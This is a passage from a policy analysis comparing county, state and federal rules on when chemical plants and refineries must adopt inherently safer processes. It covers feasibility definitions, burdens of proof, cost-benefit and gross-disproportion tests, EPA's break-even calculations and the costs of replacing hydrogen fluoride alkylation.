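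Several comparisons would cost more than one, and EPA is already proposing to cut the existing study because of its burden. They would also rest on uncertain estimates. But EPA applies its argument inconsistently. It would still require a study of alternatives for new processes, where earthquakes, human error and sabotage can favor different choices just as easily. EPA treats new processes differently because change is easier at the design stage, but that concerns cost and feasibility and does not remove the contradictions. For those processes, the proposal also sets a target of minimizing the risk of a catastrophic release. This benchmark is loose, but it shows that EPA can write one into a rule.

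## Deciding whether an alternative is feasible

If the study favours making bleach from salt, management at the bleach plant can still refuse on the ground that the change is not feasible. The county, state and federal rules all have a feasibility clause, which excuses an operator from adopting an alternative if it cannot reasonably do so. The rules define "feasible" in almost the same way, but they differ much more in who has to prove that a change is infeasible and in what the operator must do if it is feasible.

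### Four definitions

Contra Costa County's *Chapter 450-8*, the current text of the Industrial Safety Ordinance, defines an alternative as "feasible" if an operator can carry it out "in a successful manner within a reasonable period of time". The operator must consider five kinds of factor. The California Department of Industrial Relations' 2017 refinery rule, *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, uses the same definition but adds health and safety to the factors. New Jersey's definition, in *N.J. Admin. Code § 7:31-4.12*, leaves out the reasonable period and the social factors but includes public health and safety. EPA uses the term "practicability", which means much the same as the county's "feasible", except that EPA expressly counts the risks a new measure might transfer elsewhere.

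| Rule | Factors that count | Who decides, and what they must show | Who can overrule a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contra Costa ordinance | Economic, environmental, legal, social, technological | The operator, with enough evidence to satisfy the county health department | The department, then the Board of Supervisors on appeal |
| New Jersey | Environmental, public health and safety, legal, technological, economic | The operator, with a written justification | The state can reject the finding but cannot require the change |
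| EPA 2024 | Economic, environmental, legal, social, technological | The operator, which documents its finding on inherently safer designs and must satisfy the agency before it skips a passive or active measure | The agency, for passive and active measures |
| California refinery rule | Health, safety, economic, environmental, legal, social, technological | A study team recommends, and the employer must justify a rejection in writing | The state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, through ordinary enforcement |

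None of the definitions specifies how much weight each factor should get. An operator has to consider cost, but no definition sets a limit on it or establishes whether a large gain in safety can outweigh a legal difficulty. The word "successful" is equally open to interpretation. If the salt process made five percent less bleach than the chlorine process, management could consider it a failure even if a neighbour considered it a success.

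The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Guidance for Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act (TCPA) Inherently Safer Technology (IST) Review* (2012, revised 2017) lists lack of space and effects on production rate and product quality as technological factors, but Contra Costa treats product quality as part of the economic test. This classification matters where a rule limits when operators can reject an alternative on grounds of cost, because an operator can avoid the limit by describing lost output as a technical problem.

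### Who has to prove what

Contra Costa puts the burden of proof on the operator. If the health department is not satisfied with a refusal after an audit, it can issue a notice of findings that requires changes to the plant's safety program. The operator then has sixty days to make them. The operator or anyone else, including a neighbour who thinks the notice is too lenient, can appeal to the elected Board of Supervisors within thirty days. But the ordinance also says that any direction it gives the department to act is "discretionary and permissive and not mandatory", so the department can examine a refusal closely but does not have to.

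The county's lawyer once asked whether the county could go further and order a plant to use a particular inherently safer system. Under the proposal, county officers would decide which changes to require by studying similar plants around the country. The California attorney general's *Opinion No. 00-405* (Lockyer and Gonot, 2000) concluded that a county could lawfully do this to protect public health or safety. The main limit was that regulation may burden a lawful business but not destroy it.

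The current ordinance does not explicitly grant such a power. It requires the operator to put in place, as far as feasible, each inherently safer system "identified" in its own report. If the team at the bleach plant never lists the salt process, management doesn't have to prove that it is infeasible. The department would instead need to find the study inadequate, which is harder than rejecting a weak excuse.

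New Jersey requires more detailed proof. An operator that calls an alternative infeasible for economic reasons has to supply a cost-benefit analysis, and one that claims the alternative would increase overall risk has to document the difference in frequency or consequences. The state generally treats an alternative as feasible if a similar process already uses it successfully, unless the operator can show that its plant's circumstances are unique. An inspector can therefore point to another plant instead of arguing about this one. If the operator fails to prove infeasibility, the alternative counts as feasible, but the operator still does not have to adopt it.

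A New Jersey operator can therefore concede that the salt process is feasible and keep the railcars. It might therefore report its findings more candidly than an operator in Contra Costa, where admitting feasibility creates a duty to spend money. But a company lawyer might still dislike a signed statement that the plant could have removed the chlorine, since the victims of a later leak could use it in a lawsuit.

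The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection supplies a sample report to show operators what it expects. In the sample, an imaginary company considers replacing chlorine with iodine, using 150-pound cylinders instead of one-ton containers, and adding a scrubber to remove chlorine from the air after a leak. It rejects iodine, which is much safer but reacts less well, and the small cylinders, which workers would have to change too often, and chooses the scrubber. The state calls the sample very simplistic and notes that a real report would need detailed data to support each rejection. Even so, the state's example of a complete study ends with the company adding a safeguard and keeping the same amount of chlorine.

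Under EPA's rule, an operator may skip walls and alarms only by meeting the strictest standard of proof, which means satisfying the agency. The rule requires the least proof for skipping the changes that would remove the hazard.

### California's rule for refineries

California separates the people who judge feasibility from the people who would have to pay for the alternative. Its rule requires a "hierarchy of hazard controls analysis" by a team that includes at least one employee who currently works on the process. The team must document every available measure for each hazard, in a fixed order. "First order" inherent safety measures eliminate the hazard, for example by replacing a toxic chemical with a harmless one. "Second order" measures make the hazard less severe or a release less likely without added safety devices, for example by running a high-pressure system at ordinary pressure.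 Passive, active and procedural safeguards follow.

The team then writes its recommendations in the same order. It must first recommend eliminating each hazard "to the greatest extent feasible", then reducing what remains by second order measures to the greatest extent feasible, and only then covering the remaining risk with safeguards such as gas detectors.

The team must also review publicly available information on measures that refineries and related industries have already achieved in practice, or that a government agency has required or recommended. Like New Jersey's presumption, this brings in evidence that the operator doesn't control. A refinery would struggle to argue that a process isn't feasible if its own report shows a competitor using it.

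The employer must carry out each recommendation unless it shows in writing that the recommendation is infeasible, and it may not base that finding solely on cost. Unlike a county plant, it does not have to satisfy the regulator first. The workers on the team act as the check, because they know what they recommended and have a right to see the documents, including those the employer considers trade secrets.

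### The grounds for refusing

Contra Costa Health gives operators the fullest list of reasons for refusing an inherently safer system. It adapted the list from EPA guidance and from a 1994 OSHA instruction on when an employer may decline a recommendation from an accident investigation. Most of the reasons sound reasonable on their own, but people outside the plant could check some of them much more fully than others.

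| Ground for refusal | What an outsider could check | What rests on the operator's data or judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis contains a factual error | Errors about published facts, such as a chemical's properties | Errors about flows, stocks or equipment at the plant |
| A major accident could not reasonably occur | Past accidents at the plant and in the industry | How severe and how likely the team thinks a release would be |
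| Another inherently safer system is enough | Whether the operator installed it | How much hazard it removed |
| Conflict with the law | The text of the law | Very little |
| Conflict with accepted engineering codes | The text of the code | How the code applies to this equipment |
| The unit could no longer be financially operated | Market prices and typical equipment costs | Actual costs, profit margins and prices charged between units |
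| Unacceptable social impact | Traffic, noise and views | The forecast of deliveries and construction |
| Breach of a licence that nobody can modify | Nothing, without the contract | The contract, and whether the operator tried to change it |
| Higher overall risk, or another measure that lowers risk more | The method and the arithmetic | Most of the probabilities |

Outsiders can easily check only the legal ground. A resident can read a law or a published code, but would need an engineer's help to decide whether the code forbids the proposed piping. Cost and overall risk, the grounds likely to matter most for a large change, depend on information that the operator produces and usually keeps private.

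Chemical companies often buy the right to use another firm's process, and the contract may restrict modifications. An operator cannot be expected to break the contract, but it chose to sign it, which further weakens the licence ground. Contra Costa Health tells operators not to use proprietary technology as an excuse to avoid studying connected equipment and storage that the licence does not cover. An inspector would also want to see a letter asking the licensor for permission and the reply, since the ground applies only if the agreement can't be modified.

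The social ground lets the operator reject an alternative on its neighbours' behalf. The guidance gives unacceptable noise, ugly views and traffic congestion as examples. It does not require the operator to ask the neighbours, though people who live beside the bleach plant might well accept twenty more lorries of salt a week if the chlorine were removed.

The last row of the table combines two grounds on which an operator can use safeguards to justify refusing an inherently safer system. The first is that the system would lower the hazard but raise the overall risk. The second is that "an alternative measure would provide more risk reduction". That measure doesn't have to be inherently safer, so the bleach plant could cite its sealed building. An optimistic estimate of how often the building leaks would help its case.

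An operator that is unsure whether its reasons will satisfy the county can consult the department beforehand, and should then receive a written decision with the calculations and alternatives behind it. If the county published these decisions, they would gradually give "feasible" a definite meaning. A list of grounds alone doesn't do that, because two operators can cite the same ground with very different evidence.

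### When cost is an acceptable reason

Two passages in the Contra Costa guidance seem to contradict each other. Under one, a change is infeasible if it is "economically impractical, such that the process unit can no longer be financially operated". Under the other, from the ordinance, an operator may not refuse a change solely on evidence of reduced profits or increased costs. But an operator can hardly show that a unit would become unaffordable without showing increased costs.

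The passages are consistent if the guidance permits refusal only when the cost would close the unit. Suppose the bleach unit earns $4 million a year, and the salt process would add $3 million a year in electricity and loan payments. The owner would lose three quarters of the profit, but the unit would still earn $1 million a year and could keep operating, so this would not be a ground for refusal. If the salt process added $5 million a year, the unit would lose $1 million a year and the owner would eventually shut it down, which would be a ground for refusal because it is more than a fall in profits.

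A careful operator would write its refusal with both passages in mind. It would set out the unit's accounts for several years with and without the change, covering the factors the guidance names: capital investment, product quality, manufacturing costs, operability, and demolition and clean-up. It would explain why it could not recover the money by raising prices or by delaying the change until the next planned shutdown. It would show that it had considered cheaper versions, such as making part of the bleach from salt and keeping two railcars instead of six. Finally, it would give separate evidence for a reason unrelated to money, such as a lack of space for the new equipment at a safe distance from a furnace.

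An operator could easily weaken the rule at that last step. The rule excludes only refusals based "solely" on cost, so an operator whose real objection is the $3 million could avoid it by adding a paragraph about traffic or operating difficulties. The department could still reject the second reason as unconvincing, but it would have to judge the quality of that reason instead of just noting that none was given.

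The stricter test, that the unit could no longer operate, also has less legal weight than it seems to. It appears in the guidance but not in the ordinance, which mentions economic factors and bars relying solely on cost. An operator could argue that, under the ordinance, an alternative can be infeasible even if it would not force the unit to close. The test also comes close to the constitutional limit that Lockyer and Gonot described, because a rule that forced units to close could be challenged for destroying a lawful business.

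Even when the test is applied honestly, its result depends on whether profit is measured for one process unit or for the whole refinery. Communities for Better Environment's *Comment on the Proposed "Inherently Safer Systems" (ISS) Revision* (2013), a letter to the county from four labor, community and environmental groups, pointed out that a refinery earns its profit as a whole. Each unit processes material for another, so any one of them may look unprofitable in isolation. An accountant could change the result by changing the price assigned to material that passes between units. The groups wanted operators to show whether the whole facility was profitable, but the current guidance still refers to the process unit.

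### One alternative under four rules

The bleach plant's switch to salt shows where the rules differ. The example assumes that other companies already make bleach this way, that the switch would reduce overall risk, and that the plant is half a mile from a refinery, which puts it under the stricter part of EPA's 2024 rule. It also assumes that California's refinery rule covers the plant, although the rule would not actually cover a bleach plant.

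| Rule | Unit still earns $1 million a year | Unit loses $1 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Contra Costa | The plant must switch, if the county insists | The plant may refuse |
| New Jersey | The switch is feasible, but the plant may keep the chlorine | The plant can probably show infeasibility, and keeps the chlorine |
| EPA 2024 | The plant records that the switch is practicable, and may build the sealed building instead | The switch is probably not practicable, but the plant still owes another measure |
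| California refinery rule | The team recommends the switch and the plant must carry it out | Uncertain, because economic factors count but cost alone is not enough |

If the unit stays profitable after the switch, the switch is feasible under every definition. Contra Costa and California then require the plant to remove the chlorine, while New Jersey and the federal rule allow it to stay. The outcomes differ only because the rules impose different duties once a switch is found feasible. Rewriting the definition of "feasible" would therefore do little to strengthen New Jersey's rule.

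The definitions matter more when the unit loses money. Contra Costa's guidance is fairly clear, but under California's rule a plant and its regulator could dispute whether closing a unit is "cost" or something more. The federal rule has one advantage in this case, because the plant cannot use the failure of the best option as a reason to do nothing.

The comparison also assumes that the salt process appears in the study. New Jersey requires the team to identify all commercially available alternatives that minimize or eliminate the potential for a release, and California requires the team to document all the measures for each hazard. A team that left out a process already on the market would break both rules, whatever it thought of the cost.

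### What changed after the Chevron fire

Contra Costa's ordinance required plants to adopt feasible safer systems, not only to consider them, for at least a decade before the fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in August 2012. The text with the amendments of 2000, which Contra Costa Health still keeps online, contains both duties in consecutive sentences. Plants had to "consider the use of" inherently safer systems, and they had to "select and implement" them "to the greatest extent Feasible".

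The old text applied only to measures that came out of a process hazard analysis and to the design of new processes and facilities. Contra Costa County quoted this existing duty in its reply to the Chemical Safety Board's recommendations and promised to extend it to changes at the plant, major modifications and the corrective actions that follow accidents. The 2014 amendment made most of these extensions and also wrote the five-yearly study of existing processes into law. It required a written report of each study within thirty days, with an action plan and a timeline.

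The amendment also changed the wording on cost. The old ordinance required an operator that said it could not afford a system to show financial impacts "sufficiently severe" to make the system impractical. In 2013 Marilyn Langlois, who commented on the draft, asked the county to make it harder for companies to claim this. She asked how a company could call a safety investment economically infeasible while its chief executive received millions of dollars in bonuses.

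County staff replied in Contra Costa Health's *Report to the Richmond City Council and Contra Costa County Board* (2013) that the draft already had a stricter test, requiring the operator to show that the unit would no longer be financially viable. They also suggested that an operator who rejected a system on financial grounds should have to add safeguards that reduced the overall risk at least as much as that system would have. The Western States Petroleum Association, the oil industry's lobby in California, asked the county to return to the older wording and remove the financial details. It offered to give the county a general overview of how refineries review these systems, for use in educating the public.

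Neither side got the wording it wanted. The ordinance now says only that a claim of infeasibility may not rest solely on reduced profits or increased costs. It leaves out the older requirement to show severe financial impacts, the draft's stricter requirement, and any duty to compensate with other safeguards. The department's guidance still includes the closure test, but the law as written is now vaguer about cost than it was before the fire.

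The groups behind the October 2013 letter had wider concerns than cost:

- **When a study is due.** The draft required a study of an existing process only when someone recommended a major change, and that person would usually work for the oil company. The groups feared that a company could avoid the study by not making the recommendation. They had heard that the county had never carried out its own investigation of a refinery accident.
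- **Money already spent.** They wanted the county to verify the study of a new unit before the company built it. Once the unit stands, its cost becomes an economic factor against replacing it. They gave the example of the Phillips 66 refinery in Rodeo, which might install more pressurized gas storage before anyone had settled whether cooled storage was safer.
- **An unsatisfied county.** The draft required operators to satisfy the department but did not say, in the passages on safer systems, what would happen if they failed. The groups wanted this written down.

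The final ordinance addressed some of these points. Plants must study existing processes every five years, even if no one recommends a change, and tell the department as soon as a design-stage report is ready. But the department does not have to approve the report before they build. If a plant's refusal is unsatisfactory, the department has to rely on its existing general power to issue findings.

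### Why the Chemical Safety Board accepted the result

The Board had asked for more than the county adopted. It wanted plants to analyse inherently safer systems for every change and every corrective action after an accident, with the goal of reducing risk to "As Low As Reasonably Practicable". This British standard puts a heavy burden on anyone who refuses a safety measure because of its cost. The ordinance's provisions on safer systems use "greatest extent feasible" instead.

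The U.S. Chemical Safety Board identified a gap in the ordinance in its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* of May 11, 2018. The ordinance requires an analysis after an accident only if the investigation recommends a *major change*, which excludes replacing a part with an identical one. At Richmond, corrosion had thinned the pipe that failed. A new pipe of the same steel would not require an analysis, even though a steel that resists the corrosion would be inherently safer. The county answered that new state rules required separate reviews of corrosion and other damage, which should catch such cases.

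The U.S. Chemical Safety Board accepted this and closed the recommendation as an "Acceptable Alternative Action", reasoning that the county ordinance and the two sets of state refinery rules together fulfilled the recommendation's intent. It closed the matching recommendation to the city of Richmond the same day. On May 30 it did the same with the recommendation to the state, although its staff noted that California's rule also covered only major incidents and major changes.

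These decisions show that the Board found the written rules close enough to its recommendations. Its summaries cover the text of the rules but give no count of the safer systems that refineries adopted or refused, so the decisions are weak evidence that operators had begun to treat feasibility differently.

The state rules the Board relied on are also changing. The Western States Petroleum Association sued over them in 2019, and the state settled in 2024. According to a California Legislature analysis, Cal/OSHA agreed to propose amendments on the hierarchy of controls analysis, employee participation and the definition of "major change". SAFTENG's *CAL OSHA's proposed PROCESS SAFETY MANAGEMENT FOR PETROLEUM REFINERIES*, a safety consultancy's summary, reports that new or altered equipment would count as a major change only if it took operations outside established safe limits. Refineries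 would then have to carry out fewer analyses, and would decide less often whether an alternative is feasible.

The BlueGreen Alliance (2025), a coalition of unions and environmental groups, objected that the proposal weakens the protections won after the Chevron fire. By the summer of 2026, the state's environmental agency had finished amending its own refinery rules, but Cal/OSHA was still revising its rules, according to LAist's *After refinery explosions, California lawmakers move to preserve safety rules*. A union-backed bill, SB 966, would establish the workers' role in safety reviews by statute. The oil lobby opposed it, arguing that it would override the settlement.

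### The case for leaving the decision to the operator

The people who run a plant know things that no inspector can learn in a visit, such as which valve sticks in cold weather, how the night shift copes when a pump fails, and which drawing has been wrong for years. Because of details like these, a change that works at one plant may fail at another. The Contra Costa proposal of 2000 would have let county officers order changes based on studies of other plants, and an engineer could reasonably worry about such decisions.

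Equipment also interacts in ways that a study can miss. Specialists designed the change to a smaller hydrogen peroxide reactor, yet it created an explosive mist further down the line. At the bleach plant, the salt process would bring in hydrogen, a heavy electrical load and a new way for production to stop suddenly. The town's waterworks might depend on the bleach, and an official who orders the switch to protect neighbours from chlorine may overlook the risk to their drinking water if the new unit fails.

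Converting an existing plant can be dangerous as well as costly. Workers have to empty and dismantle equipment that has held chlorine for decades, often while the rest of the site keeps running. They then start up a process that none of them has operated before.

It also matters who is responsible if a redesign fails. If a regulator orders a redesign and the redesigned system explodes, the operator's workers are harmed and the operator faces the claims. Lockyer and Gonot concluded that a county would not increase its own risk of liability by ordering a safer system. That reassured the county, but it also means the county would not pay for a mistake in its order.

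Add-on safeguards sometimes work better than removing a hazard. County staff illustrated this in 2013 by comparing driving with flying. Driving is inherently safer, because a car that breaks down can stop at the side of the road, but airlines have added so many safeguards that flying carries less risk. An operator with a strong record of maintaining its safeguards might fairly ask to rely on them instead of removing the hazard.

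These arguments are serious, and the first settles who should carry out the study, but they are less convincing as reasons to let the operator make the final decision. Every feasibility clause described here already lets an operator cite technical obstacles, and Contra Costa and New Jersey expressly accept a higher overall risk as a reason to refuse. If dismantling the chlorine system would endanger workers more than keeping it would endanger the town, the operator can say so and supply the figures. Full discretion adds only the right to refuse changes that are feasible and reduce the overall risk. Site knowledge and hidden interactions can't justify that right, because the operator has already taken them into account in assessing feasibility and risk.

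Operators also redesign their plants when it is profitable. Refineries change the crude oil they process, and Langlois pointed out in 2013 that oil with more sulphur can increase corrosion and the danger of fire. County staff agreed that a change of crude significantly alters the chemistry of the process and said the draft already required a safety review for it. Refineries switch crudes despite the possibility of hidden interactions, and they manage the danger by studying the change, testing it and introducing it in stages. They could do the same with a change meant to improve safety.

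The airline comparison can also be used to argue against discretion. Regulators certify aircraft and investigators publish the causes of crashes, so airlines do not decide for themselves whether their safeguards are good enough. A chemical company that wanted the same trust would have to accept similar scrutiny of its plants' failure rates.

The strongest remaining argument is that regulators may judge badly. Contra Costa has only seven facilities to oversee, so its engineers can get to know each one. The federal duty to study alternatives covers some 1,500 existing plants, according to E&E News' *EPA targets Biden-era chemical accident prevention regs*, and EPA could not examine every refusal with the same care. The four groups' letter raised a similar doubt about the county's own staff, who would have to check financial claims that refineries were likely to keep secret. An overworked regulator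 may accept nearly every refusal, or reject a sound one because it doesn't understand the plant.

A rule can reduce that danger without giving up review. The regulator can leave the choice of design to the operator, who knows the plant best, and examine only the reasons for refusing alternatives, starting with those that similar plants already use. It can also ask an outside engineer for a second opinion, which Contra Costa's ordinance allows during audits. Under such a rule, the operator has to explain why an alternative used at similar plants would not work at its own.

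## Weighing the cost of an alternative

No feasibility clause sets a limit on cost, so an operator that calls a safer process too expensive has to set one itself. It usually compares the price of the change with the harm the change would prevent. To do this, it has to decide whose losses to count, how many years to include, how heavily to discount future costs and benefits, and how to account for disasters that have never happened. These choices often determine whether the change looks too expensive.

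### A $150 million retrofit

Suppose a refinery could replace a dangerous process for $150 million. Each year, the old process has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $20 billion, and the new one removes that chance. These figures are invented, but the cost of the disaster is within the range of real ones. EPA (2024) estimates that the 1989 explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, which killed 23 workers, caused about $2 billion in deaths, injuries and property damage. The gas release at Bhopal killed more than 3,700 people. At the $10.4 million that EPA assigns to each death, that comes to over $38 billion, not counting injuries.

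Multiplying the chance by the loss gives an expected benefit of $2 million a year, or $60 million over 30 years. Economists give later benefits less weight because money not spent today could earn a return. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a dollar of benefit in the thirtieth year counts as 41 cents, and all 30 years of benefits are worth about $39 million today. The retrofit costs nearly four times as much as it is expected to save, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test.

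| What the operator assumes | Expected benefit | Extra cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses, 30 years, 3 percent | $39 million | $150 million | Refuse |
| Only the $1 billion the firm itself would bear | $2 million | $150 million | Refuse |
| 7 percent instead of 3 | $25 million | $150 million | Refuse |
| 10 years instead of 30 | $17 million | $150 million | Refuse |
| No such disaster on record, so none counted | Nothing | $150 million | Refuse |
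| A yearly chance of 1 in 2,000 | $196 million | $150 million | Adopt |
| A new plant, where the safer design adds $30 million | $39 million | $30 million | Adopt |

The second row shows how the retrofit might look to the firm's accountants. A company cannot lose more than it owns, and its insurers and creditors absorb part of even that. If the firm would bear only $1 billion of the $20 billion, the retrofit saves it $100,000 a year, and the price is more than seventy times the benefit. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2023), the cost study for the 2024 federal rule, describes two recent accidents in detail, and both companies went bankrupt afterwards. One was TPC Group, whose chemical plant in Port Neches, Texas, exploded in November 2019. The explosions did an estimated $150 million of damage to homes and businesses outside the plant, and officials ordered more than 50,000 people to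 leave. A firm that expects a disaster to bankrupt it has little financial reason to care whether the damage is $2 billion or $20 billion.

The last row shows how much the cost of a safer design depends on the age of the plant. A company designing a new unit pays only the difference in cost between two designs, while the owner of a working unit pays for the whole replacement, although the danger to the neighbours is the same. A firm can therefore make a safer process unaffordable by building the dangerous one first, as the four groups warned Contra Costa County.

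The period and the discount rate matter because the firm pays for a retrofit at once and the benefits arrive over many years. An operator that counts only ten years, perhaps because its business plan ends there, leaves out more than half the benefit of equipment that will last thirty. A high discount rate has a similar effect because it gives later benefits less weight. Neither choice is dishonest, since a plant may close in ten years, but an operator that assumes a short life for the plant when assessing safety equipment should assume the same when assessing an expansion.

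The probability of disaster is the least certain number in the calculation and the one that affects the result most. The retrofit breaks even if the true probability is about 1 in 2,600 a year instead of 1 in 10,000. The National Research Council warned that such estimates tend to be too low, and the decision would be reversed if the true probability were four times the estimate.

Accident records cannot settle whether an alternative is worth its cost, because they can easily miss rare disasters. The stricter part of the 2024 federal rule covered 662 plants in 2023. If each plant carried the risk in this example, expected losses would total $1.3 billion a year, yet there would be about an even chance that ten years of records contained no such disaster. An analyst who relied only on records with no disasters would count the danger as zero.

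### Gross disproportion

British law handles this uncertainty by making an alternative harder to refuse. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a widow's claim that the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, a mine owner had to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road, an underground passage that miners use to get to and from their work. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), a legal charity's summary of the case, this duty was absolute. The owner could escape civil liability only by proving that avoiding the breach was not "reasonably practicable", a narrower term than "physically possible".

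In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith described weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, whether in money, time or trouble. The owner meets the burden of proof only "if it be shown that there is a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. An owner therefore loses when the two are roughly equal or when the evidence is too poor to compare them.

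Asquith gave no number for "gross". An analyst can supply one by multiplying the expected benefit by a factor and allowing refusal only if the cost exceeds the result. With an illustrative factor of 3, the refinery would have to spend up to about $118 million, so it could still refuse the $150 million retrofit. With a factor of 10, the limit rises to about $392 million and it would have to go ahead. The decision changes at a factor of about 3.8, so whoever picks the factor decides the case. A rule that adopted Asquith's words without a number would leave that choice to the operator first and to a court or regulator afterwards.

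A factor above one is reasonable because the estimated probabilities may be too low, and because the people who would be hurt are mostly not the people who would save the $150 million. But if the estimates are accurate, a factor of 10 makes a firm spend as much as $392 million to prevent $39 million of expected harm. That money might protect many more people if spent on something else.

No plausible factor makes up for leaving out most of the losses. If the refinery counts only its own $1 billion in losses, even a factor of 10 gives a spending limit of about $20 million, so it rejects the alternative. A rule based on gross disproportion would have to require the operator to count harm to everyone.

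### EPA's break-even test

EPA faced the same problem for a whole industry. It had estimates of what the 2024 rule would cost but no data on how many accidents each requirement would prevent, so it could not calculate the rule's benefit. In both 2024 and 2026 it instead used a break-even test, calculating how much harm a rule would have to prevent to repay its cost, and the two tests led to opposite conclusions.

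In its 2026 proposal, EPA considers only the plants that would have to adopt a safety measure. The measures would cost $168.7 million a year, averaged over ten years at a 3 percent discount rate. Accidents at those plants cost an average of $277.57 million a year from 2014 to 2023, so the measures would have to eliminate about 60 percent of accident costs to justify their cost. Including the studies that plants must do before adopting a measure raises the cost to $208.9 million a year and the share to 75 percent. EPA writes that it knows of no data to suggest that the measures would cut accident costs by half, "much less three-quarters".

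This target is demanding, and EPA was right to compare the cost of the measures with the cost of accidents at the same plants. But the accident figure is too low by an unknown amount because, as EPA says in a footnote, it omits some damages the agency could not express in dollars. The 2023 cost study lists many of them, including emergency services, lost production, legal costs, long-term illness and the fall in value of nearby homes. If the omitted losses equalled the recorded ones, accidents would cost $555 million a year, and the measures would have to prevent 30 percent of that to cover their cost, or 38 percent if the cost of the studies is included.

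The missing data also count equally against both positions, because EPA has no evidence on whether the measures would halve accident costs. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), from a group of former EPA staff, points out that the accident data predate the rule's core provisions. Data on accidents up to 2023 therefore cannot show the effect of measures that nobody yet had to adopt.

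In 2024 EPA compared the cost of the entire rule, $256.9 million a year, with the cost of accidents at every plant in the programme, which averaged $540 million a year from 2016 to 2020. To break even, the rule would have had to prevent slightly less than half of those accident costs, or about 47 average accidents out of roughly 100 a year. Preventing one very large accident would also have been enough, since the costliest in the period did $700 million of damage. The median accident cost only $50,000. Reported on-site property damage fell from $862 million in 2018 to $32 million in 2020, so any average depends heavily on the years it covers.

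EPA then argued that the omitted losses were probably large. According to insurance data it cited, lost production typically costs two or three times as much as property damage. A study of house prices by Dennis Guignet and colleagues found that accidents with effects outside the plant lowered nearby home values by 2 to 3 percent for about a decade, an average of $5,350 per home. The loss totaled $39.5 billion across the communities near 661 plants. EPA also gave weight to catastrophes on the scale of Pasadena or Bhopal, which were absent from the five years of data. It judged the costs "reasonable in comparison to its expected benefits".

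Not all of these losses can be added to the total in full. A fall in house prices partly reflects the fear of injury and damage that EPA counts elsewhere, as the agency acknowledged. When one refinery shuts, others may sell more petrol, so its lost production is not entirely a loss to society. But the 2026 calculation counts none of the fall in house prices, and the estimate of that fall is so much larger than the recorded accident costs that including even a fraction of it would change the result.

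Neither calculation is very informative about inherently safer technology. To arrive at $168.7 million, EPA averaged the prices of measures such as stronger piping, gas cameras, sprinklers, alarms and storage tank covers. It left out its two examples of full conversion to a safer chemical, reasoning that a plant could always choose something cheaper. The resulting estimate was $4.4 million in equipment for each refinery and about $550,000 for each chemical plant, once every five years. EPA did not subtract what plants might save by using more efficient equipment, or add the cost of stopping production to install it. A reader of the 2026 proposal could easily conclude that EPA had found safer processes too expensive, when it had mainly priced add-on safeguards.

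EPA did include conversion when it estimated the cost of studies. It assumed that judging whether a project is practicable costs 1.2 percent of the project's price. For a refinery considering a new process to replace hydrogen fluoride, that came to $4.4 million, almost exactly what EPA expected the refinery to spend on cheaper equipment instead. EPA assumed that none of these refineries would adopt the new process, yet they accounted for 85 percent of the cost of all practicability studies in the first five years.

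For a chemical plant, by contrast, the practicability study would cost about $34,000 over five years, plus about $13,000 for the initial evaluation of each process. The American Chemistry Council still singled out the required analysis as an unnecessary burden, according to Chemical Processing's *EPA Introduces Overhauled Accident Planning Rules for Chemical Plants*. If EPA's estimates are roughly right, that complaint is much stronger for refineries than for the council's own members.

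### Hydrogen fluoride in refineries

Refineries make high-octane petrol through alkylation, which uses a strong acid to join small molecules into larger ones. In EPA's 2026 data, 43 American refineries use hydrogen fluoride (HF) as the acid. HF is lethal at 30 parts per million and can drift for miles. Other refineries use sulfuric acid, and in 2021 Chevron started up the first commercial unit based on ionic liquids, which are salts that are liquid at low temperatures. Solid catalysts are a third option. Since alternatives are already in use, the dispute is mostly about cost.

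EPA found estimates of $50 million to $900 million for modifying or replacing an HF unit. The lowest came from a technology company, Exelus, which did not give the unit's size. The highest was for the Torrance refinery in California and included $300 million for a plant to regenerate used sulfuric acid. Size explains much of the rest of the range, because the costs of the projects in EPA's list differ less when divided by each unit's daily output.

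| Project | Work | Barrels a day | Cost | Cost per daily barrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chevron, Salt Lake City | Conversion from HF to ionic liquid | 4,500 | $87 million | $19,000 |
| Delek, Louisiana | New sulfuric acid unit | 6,000 | $103 million | $17,000 |
| Valero, Houston | New sulfuric acid unit | 13,000 | $300 million | $23,000 |
| Valero, St. Charles | New sulfuric acid unit | 25,000 | $400 million | $16,000 |
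| Torrance | Conversion from HF to sulfuric acid | 30,000 | $900 million | $30,000 |

Delek and Valero paid about as much per barrel to add new units as Chevron did to convert an old one. A refinery that converts therefore pays roughly the full price of a new unit. For a refinery building its first unit, the added cost is only any extra it pays for a sulfuric acid unit over an HF unit. Estimates also vary with their source. Two suppliers of the technology put a sulfuric acid unit of 25,000 barrels a day at about $150 million, far below the $400 million that Valero expected to spend on one of that size. The American Fuel and Petrochemical Manufacturers, the refiners' association, called $100 million to $500 million more realistic. The suppliers want to sell units and the association has fought the rule in court, so completed projects are better evidence than either group's estimates.

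EPA's data allow a rough comparison of costs and benefits. Over the ten years to 2023, accidents at the 43 refineries cost an average of $31.8 million per refinery, or $3.2 million a year. If conversion prevented all such accidents for 30 years, it would save about $62 million per refinery at a 3 percent discount rate. That is well below $300 million, the midpoint of the refiners' range for the cost of conversion, and also below the $87 million cost of Chevron's smaller project.

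The true saving would be smaller, because replacing HF does not prevent accidents elsewhere in a refinery. The 43 refineries had about 61 reportable accidents in the decade. About 45 accidents involved HF, spread across some 139 facilities of all kinds, so many of the refineries' accidents must have involved other substances.

On recorded losses alone, most refineries could reasonably refuse to convert. The argument for conversion depends on losses outside the record, above all from a large HF release over a city. If conversion costs $300 million, those other losses would have to average about $12 million a year for each refinery to justify it. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $12 billion disaster would be enough, and nobody can confirm or rule out such a risk from ten years of accidents.

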